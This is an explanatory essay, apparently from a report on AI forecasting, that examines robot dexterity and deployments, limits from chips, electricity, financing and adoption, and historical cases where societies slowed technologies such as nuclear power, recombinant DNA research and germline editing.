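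Goldberg agrees that simulation works for walking, flying and even backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic bumps in a surface, which nobody can measure or model well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot's ability to do a backflip is therefore almost no evidence that it can clear a table, even though the backflip looks much harder.

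### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued in September 2025 that more video will not be enough to teach robots dexterity. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had put the raw signal into a form that suited each problem. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands with methods that grew out of the telephone network. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording it, sending it or playing it back.

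A human hand has a great deal of touch information to record. It has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

The films support Brooks less than he suggests, because the woman still lit the match after losing the feeling in her fingertips. She took longer, though, and could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A better example, which he gives in reply to a reader, is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, where a camera can't help, and picking out the right object by feel.

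Brooks also cites Holson's challenges as things robots could not do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots did most of them, with a success rate of about half. That is not human dexterity, but Brooks plainly underestimated how far the existing methods would go. He also criticised Figure for relying on video, and the company seems to have come around to his view on touch. Its newer robots have touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms.

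He also complains that robots learn to go straight from what they sense now to what they do next, while people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models short-term and long-term memory, which let them do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. This fixes part of the problem, though memory isn't the same as planning.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with "even minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers. Huang had said six months earlier that the problem was a few years from being solved. Judging by GEN-1, ten years looks too long for simple, repetitive handling by robots in general, not just humanoids. Brooks's estimate still seems reasonable for hands that can do whatever a nurse or an electrician does.

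### Fifty steps at 99%

A robot can do each step of a chore well and still usually fail at the whole chore, because every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a chore with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step chore therefore succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

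Like LeCun's argument about language models, this assumes the robot can't recover from a mistake. A robot that gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% reliable at each step. GEN-1 can recover from some mistakes. If a washer slips in its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

Generalist also says the model folded more than 200 boxes in a row without help. A robot that succeeded exactly 99% of the time would fold 200 in a row only about once in seven or eight tries. So either the true rate is higher or the company picked a good run.

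Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules for Figure's home tests. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, and an attempt counted as a failure if anyone stepped in for safety. In the living room, it had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute over each. Across all tasks, it succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts. If its success rate was the same on the toy task, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. To clear the room on 95% of attempts, it would need to handle each toy correctly 99.6% of the time, making about a tenth as many errors.

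The robots had also practised these three chores elsewhere, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, so only the homes and objects were new. They were allowed up to three minutes to fold a towel, and would have to fold much faster than that to meet Erdil's forecast of folding laundry at human speed by the end of 2027.

### What robots have done at work

A video of a humanoid robot may show autonomous work, a rehearsed demonstration or a machine under remote control. Brooks said in January that all the live demonstrations of object handling he knew of were remotely controlled. Deployments are better evidence, but companies tend to publish hours worked and parts handled without saying how often a person had to help.

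| Robot | Work | Amount | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in South Carolina | Loading sheet metal for welding | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Target of none; actual figure unpublished |
| Leju's Kuavo, Chinese bearing factory | Loading and moving parts | 1,000 hours, 60,000 parts, over 98% success | Not published |
| Xiaomi's CyberOne 02, Xiaomi car factory | Sorting console panels | 8 hours 5 minutes | Not published |
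| 1X's NEO, homes | Household chores | On sale, with US deliveries planned for 2026 | Remote operators for harder jobs |

The best-known deployment is at BMW. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month project in which its robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays. But 1,250 hours of work is only 125 such shifts, or about six months, so the rest of the time presumably went on setting up and practising. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Figure's chief executive boasted of a "fleet" doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, while BMW's spokesperson said that until March a single robot was practising outside production hours. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the whole project used two robots.

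Figure's robot was supposed to load three parts every 84 seconds, but the company's reported total of 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours averages one cycle every 150 seconds. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the rest of the line, so the average doesn't prove it was slow. Figure also aimed to place all the parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. At 84 seconds a cycle, a robot that just reached 99% would still get about four cycles wrong every shift. It would need 99.84% to have an even chance of a shift without errors.

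Leju publishes more than most companies. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives a loading time of 35 to 40 seconds for Leju's robots, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The 1,000 hours seem to be the combined total for about a dozen robots over a year, because if each robot had worked that long, it would have handled only a few parts an hour. A combined total of 1,000 hours would be only about two working weeks per robot.

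Xiaomi's robots did a single job in their test, and one dropped a panel, which another machine picked up. According to *Два гуманоидных робота Xiaomi отработали на автомобильном заводе более 8 часов* (2026), the company hasn't said how many parts the robots sorted or how many mistakes they made.

Home robots are further behind. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X will sell NEO for $20,000 with "basic autonomy", and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar chores. This could be a good product and a good way to collect data, but a chore done by a remote operator doesn't show what the robot can do by itself.

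### Falls, batteries and the cost of an hour

Walking humanoids keep their balance by putting a lot of energy through their motors whenever they wobble. If one falls anyway, Brooks explains, its flailing metal legs carry that energy and can badly injure someone. The danger rises steeply with size, so a small robot falling harmlessly doesn't show that a full-size one is safe. He advises people to stay three metres away from any walking full-size humanoid.

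Factories can fence robots off from people, and BMW added barriers and partitions for its pilot, but a robot meant to help someone out of bed has to work right next to that person. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who seems to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of a humanoid called Digit, said that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot safe enough to leave its fenced area in a factory, which would mean autumn 2027. Brooks replied, "Please don't hold your breath".

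Batteries are a smaller problem. Xiaomi's robots had to recharge after about three hours of work. Xiaomi hasn't disclosed how long charging takes, but if it takes an hour, a factory would need four robots to keep three working. This raises the cost of using robots but doesn't prevent it.

The cost of a humanoid robot is uncertain. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study by the consultancy NEXERY that puts the price of a system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, roughly $100,000 to $230,000. A $150,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years (both optimistic guesses) would cost $12.50 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision, which is cheap compared with an American factory worker. But at Kuavo's speed, a robot needs two and a half hours to do the loading a skilled worker does in one, so the cost of that work rises to about $31.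 If the robot wears out after one year, it rises to about $94.

NEXERY expects a robot to pay for itself in under a year in labour-intensive plants once the price falls to about 1.3 million koruna, around the end of the decade. Nobody has yet published evidence of a humanoid paying for itself on a car assembly line. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a more useful measure, which the Chinese maker AGIBOT proposed in October 2026. It multiplies the number of robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark. With a skilled worker as the benchmark, an hour of Kuavo's loading would count as 0.4 hours.

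### What better AI research could fix

Much of the lag comes from robots' own software, which better research would directly improve. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that changing how a model learns from a fixed amount of robot data let it beat several industry systems with only public data and 16 graphics processors. Software also affects cost, because a robot that works twice as fast costs half as much per job. Generalist credits GEN-1's speed partly to learning from experience and partly to a new way of running the model. If AI does automate AI research in 2027, these software obstacles should shrink first.

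Some of a robot's limits are in its body, and training can't fix them. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. According to Brooks, nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. AI could help engineers design better ones, but somebody would still have to build them and test them until they wear out. Over months of daily use at BMW, the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure on Figure's robots, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

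Proving that robots are safe is the hardest step to speed up. A standard statistical rule says that it takes about 3*n* hours without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that accidents happen less than once in *n* hours. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, its maker would need about 300,000 hours without an injury, which is 240 times Figure's total at BMW. A thousand robots working ordinary weeks could log those hours in two months. But they would have to work among people, because testing robots behind a fence shows very little about what happens when one falls on someone.

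## Could chips, electricity, money or slow adoption set the limit?

Training runs and experiments use chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably keep roughly quadrupling the compute used in their biggest training runs each year until 2030. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by then. Electricity would run short first, then chips.

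### Chips and electricity

The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If the trend continues, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and training to last three times as long, which together divide the power needed by 24. The run would then need about 5.6 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the average power used by all American data centres in 2024.

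Power has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record is now about 1.1 GW, at Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, and at that pace it would reach 6 GW in about two years, unless local opposition holds up construction. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Together, the two rates suggest that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2024 study assumed.

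Chips now look like the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading developers have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year, which would take it from 20% to about 80% in five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

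Computing power and memory are already in short supply. In April, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and You reports that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% by May. The 2024 study named high-bandwidth memory as one of two things holding back chip production, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that supply constraints have given the three remaining big memory makers unprecedented power over prices. The memory shortage is making AI more expensive, but it hasn't stopped chip output from growing. The computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

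Chinese developers face a much tighter limit because of export controls. A big Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

AI companies may not choose to do the largest training runs they could. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If nobody has done a bigger one by the end of 2026, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take 4.5-fold growth every year, close to the historical rate. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and METR found that the company's progress sped up anyway.

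### How long can spending keep doubling?

Money has a more obvious limit, because there is only so much of it. You estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres would approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending is multiplied by *r* each year and world output by *g*, the time for spending to go from 1% of output to a share of *s*% is:

years = ln(*s*) / ln(*r*/*g*)

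With world output growing 5% a year before inflation is taken out (an assumption), the formula gives:

| Share of world output | If spending doubles yearly | If it grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 25% | 5.0 years | 6.7 years |

The second column matters more because its 70% growth rate is about how fast the biggest technology companies have been increasing their investment. The world spends roughly a quarter of its output on all investment, so AI spending at the level in the last row would leave nothing for houses, roads or other factories. Even 5% of output seems hard to reach unless AI is already making the world much richer. Spending growth will therefore probably fall well below its present rate by about 2030, and quite possibly by 2028.

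Financial analysts expect it to happen sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", will spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and that their spending will then stay roughly flat until 2030. Such forecasts tend to rise, though. In January, the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totaled about $640 billion. By October, the total was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

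The world's stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the computing power added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then levels off while chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. If no chips wear out, the total stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Even if spending halved, the stock would grow by about 39% that year. You makes the same point without the arithmetic, and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. In the terms used earlier, a spending limit alone would cause a slowdown rather than a cap.

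### Borrowed money

The technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of what they earned. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year while the cash from their operations grew only 23%, so investment would catch up with that cash around the third quarter. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* has since reported that the five spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its own spending.

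Some people in the industry think capital is already the main bottleneck. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is nearly $50 billion in loans for Anthropic's new data centres and chips, a programme the company had announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion.

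A special company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments gradually repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise wanted 8.5% interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75%. The unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment, which explains part of the difference.

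This is good evidence that lenders will finance AI companies now, but weaker evidence that they would finance a much larger buildout. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 GW through 2028. If each gigawatt cost as much as in the first deal and Broadcom backed the same share, it would be guaranteeing roughly $600 billion. If demand for AI computing collapsed, lenders would call on the guarantee just as Broadcom was losing chip sales, which would make it less able to pay.

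Shareholders are also getting nervous. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

### What gets cheaper anyway

A shortage of chips or money would delay some kinds of progress much more than others, because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

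Costs fall fastest for new capabilities. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Suppose a task needs $1,000 of computing today and a person would do it for $100. AI becomes cheaper in 11 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, and in 18 months if they fall 4.7-fold.

Better chips explain little of this fall in cost. Without them, the cost would still have fallen about tenfold a year, assuming that what a dollar of hardware can do improves by 30% a year. The rest comes from things like smaller models that perform as well as older large ones, more efficient ways of running models, and competition on price.

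One reader of the article, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from investors subsidising customers. Subsidies probably don't explain much of it. A 13-fold yearly fall over five years cuts the price by a factor of about 370,000. If AI companies had charged the full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, the true cost would still have fallen more than eightfold a year. Another reader made the stronger objection that real work also involves retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that these don't get cheaper nearly as fast.

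*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the best models of the day rises by a factor of 3 to 18. So slower growth in compute would mainly delay the biggest training runs and limit how many experiments researchers can do and how many customers can use the best models at once. It would do much less to stop today's abilities from becoming cheap. The software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo debate is a scenario in which the supply of chips is already fixed, so a chip shortage alone wouldn't rule it out.

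### Are the returns good enough?

Investors will keep funding AI only if it earns the money back. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion a year and thinks it would need $2–3 trillion to justify the planned investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. He thinks a bubble is probable. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics said that sustained investment would require about $2 trillion by the early 2030s, which he called very unlikely.

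Growing from $300 billion to $2 trillion in five years means growing 46% a year. That is fast for an industry of this size, but AI companies have recently grown much faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. "Very unlikely" therefore seems too strong, though reaching $2 trillion would require customers to give AI a lot of work that they now pay people to do.

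Chips, electricity, money and slow adoption haven't set the limit yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the group's own staff. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. Big companies are still buying AI. In a PYMNTS survey of 180 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them. But technology executives are the people most likely to favour technology spending, and their budgets don't show whether the spending is profitable.

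The AI boom also adds less to American economic growth than headlines about it propping up the economy suggest. According to IBTimes UK, the economist Jason Furman put its contribution at 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points of growth. He also estimated that imports make up about 75% of data centre investment. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so the price of a Taiwanese chip is added as investment and then subtracted as an import.

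Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% during the boom. By a rough calculation, if three quarters of the increase went on imports, domestic production rose by less than 0.2% of GDP. Goldman Sachs economists, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, found that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, while Capital Economics says it added 0.3 percentage points. Epoch AI argues that official figures understate growth by about 0.3 points because they miss value created by companies such as Nvidia, which design chips in America and have them made abroad.

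All of these estimates mainly measure how building AI affects the economy. They provide very little evidence about whether using AI makes workers more productive, and the revenue will have to come from its use.

### If investment fell

A fall in investment would hurt the American economy less than its size suggests. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% yearly drop would take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth. Paul Krugman, in the same discussion as Furman, suggested that most of the lost spending would hit Taiwan and Korea. Americans would mostly be affected through the stock market, because people who have grown richer from AI shares have been spending more. Furman said that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions, but Bernstein worried that hidden borrowing could make a crash in AI shares worse.

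A crash would matter most to AI companies that have promised to pay for chips years in advance. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and payments on leases like the five-year one described above stay the same when revenue falls. If such a company failed, its lenders would take the chips and presumably rent them to someone else, perhaps at a lower price. That could delay the next frontier model by a year or more, but existing models might become cheaper to run. A recession could also speed up the replacement of workers. Furman fears that companies would lay people off and never rehire them because AI was doing their jobs.

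### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even cheap and capable AI has no effect until people use it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive at the pace people and institutions change. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too.

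Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. A new model can appear every few months, but a hospital that wants to use one has to find out where it fails, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and often satisfy a regulator. Mistakes have serious consequences in medicine and similar fields, so adoption there is slow for good reasons. They also distrust figures on how many people have tried AI as a measure of adoption. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

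Electricity is the main precedent cited for slow adoption. Older factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains required a different factory design. Rinehart (2026) gave the same account in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee and noted that the change did not come until after 1914–17, more than thirty years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

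Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mostly on organisations, which can be slow to adopt AI even while individuals adopt it fast. AI does have advantages that could speed its adoption. It doesn't need new wires, it reaches anyone with an internet connection, and it can help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast about AI in 2040 says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. But a mathematician can start using AI alone in an afternoon, which a hospital can't do.

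A better reply is that the most consequential adoption may involve only a handful of companies. If AI automates AI research, its developers don't have to wait for hospitals or anyone else to adopt it, and they have strong reasons to move quickly. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Slow adoption in the wider economy would reduce revenue and eventually the money available for chips, but it wouldn't directly stop an intelligence explosion inside one laboratory.

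Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted this. In November 2025 they wrote an essay with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until something much stronger exists, and that a system able to do essentially everything people can would not be normal if developers built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about whether that is likely. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after such a breakthrough.

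### Amdahl's law

The bottleneck argument has a simple mathematical form, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 80% of the process becomes instant, the remaining 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole process is five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from that 20%. Halving the time it takes would make the whole process ten times as fast as it was originally.

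Drug development is a good example. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, because approval takes so long. Suppose finding a drug takes three years and testing and approving it takes seven (invented but not unrealistic numbers). An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven, making the process only about 1.4 times as fast. The report forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030.

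Amdahl's law limits how soon one drug arrives, but not how many arrive. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could find the patients and money for ten times as many trials, then ten times as many drugs would reach patients, though each would still take seven years. AI could also choose candidates that fail less often, so fewer trials would be wasted. And the faster everything else gets, the more it is worth spending to shorten the slow part. Some of the delay is biological, because nobody can learn what a drug does to people over five years in less than five years. The rest comes from recruitment, paperwork and rules, which people can change.

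## How often have societies deliberately stopped a useful technology?

Rules slow drug development, and rules, protests and professional taboos have held some technologies back for decades. Nobody has a complete list of these cases, and most existing lists come from people who were looking for examples of restraint.

### Where the cases come from

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed about ten fields in which she guessed that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed something valuable, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and much of medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace was answering people who thought that slowing a technology would be unheard of. A few examples were enough to answer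 them, so she did not need to count failed attempts to slow a technology.

AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded, studied some cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming and asking around, then pick the promising ones. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists eleven "plausible cases" that they haven't examined, from airships to land mines and other weapons.

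The legal scholar Matthijs Maas searched more widely and listed about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts a sample of them by cause, and many of the causes don't involve deliberate intervention. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas blames the early decline of electric cars on the masculine image of petrol cars, though poor batteries seem at least as likely a cause. His most impressive figure is that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

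Lists of technologies that people held back can't tell us how often an attempt to hold one back succeeds. For that, it is better to start from the attempts. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, reviewed twelve moratoria, five of them on science and technology:

- Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them within months.
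- The United States has limited federal money for research on embryos and fetuses, on and off, since the 1970s. Work with private and state money continued.
- After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep became public in 1997, scientific societies and companies agreed not to clone people. Congress never passed a ban, but there is still no confirmed human clone.
- Flu researchers stopped making bird flu more transmissible between mammals for about a year from January 2012. The US government paused funding for such work in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017.
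- European governments blocked new genetically modified crops from 1999 to 2004, while American farmers planted them widely.

Of the five cases Herzog and Parson chose, only the moratorium on cloning people stopped an activity everywhere for many years. That success rate is a very rough guide, because the sample is tiny and they chose it for lessons about climate engineering.

### Nuclear power in the United States

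In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973. No American reactor that began construction between 1979 and 2012 has produced power.

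AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes both increases to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts couldn't establish whether activists intended this result or the regulator just had little reason to care about cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that regulators generally get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well.

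Many people instead date the decline of nuclear power to 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident injured nobody but turned public opinion against nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, found that utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. They estimated that the United States would have about 200 more reactors without the accident, based on a comparison with a weighted mix of other countries.

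That estimate is probably much too high. The same study implies that reactors would be about three times as powerful and the American grid nearly five times its present size, far more than anyone needed. Poberejsky and Gex also cite earlier research that dates 40% of the cancellations to before the accident. Electricity demand was growing too slowly to justify all the planned plants, and coal was a strong competitor. Some utilities also managed their projects badly. One in Washington State tried to build five plants of three different designs at once and defaulted on its bonds. Regulation was probably a major cause of the rise in costs, but utilities would have cancelled many of the missing reactors anyway.

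The country also gave up less than early hopes for nuclear power suggest. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Switching a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, or 4% of what Americans spend on power. Replacing natural gas would save almost no money. Cleaner air would save thousands of lives a year, but utilities don't earn money from that benefit.

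Nuclear power slowed severely in the United States but was not blocked, and other countries made different choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is building more than ten reactors.

### Asilomar, a pause that ended

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the risks. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but according to Herzog and Parson all of them complied.

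The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, matched safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment and let all but two especially risky kinds of experiment resume. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks. Most private companies followed the guidelines too, partly to avoid the stricter laws that Congress was considering.

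Asilomar is a good precedent for slowing a technology, but not for blocking one. Scientists with strong reasons to continue held off while they worked out precautions, but they always expected to resume. The safety rules also didn't address deliberate misuse.

### Edited babies

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it practical, and an international summit that December called it irresponsible to try it in patients before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. His work also led to a third birth. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

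No other births have been confirmed since. Grace finds this restraint notable because many countries arrived at it without an explicit agreement, even though human genetic engineering might make them more competitive. But any advantage would take decades to appear. And parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few families need editing.

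The norm against creating gene-edited babies is also weaker than the record suggests. He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred others, but nobody stopped him before the edited babies were born. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

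The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union had little need for biological ones. It still cheated for about twenty years. The treaty had some value, though. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today.

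### Booms, sunlight and mirror bacteria

The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, two years after Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner. The Anglo-French Concorde flew mostly over oceans until 2003, and only 14 entered airline service. The ban was easy to enforce because nobody can hide a sonic boom, and ordinary jets could make the same trips more slowly. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it.

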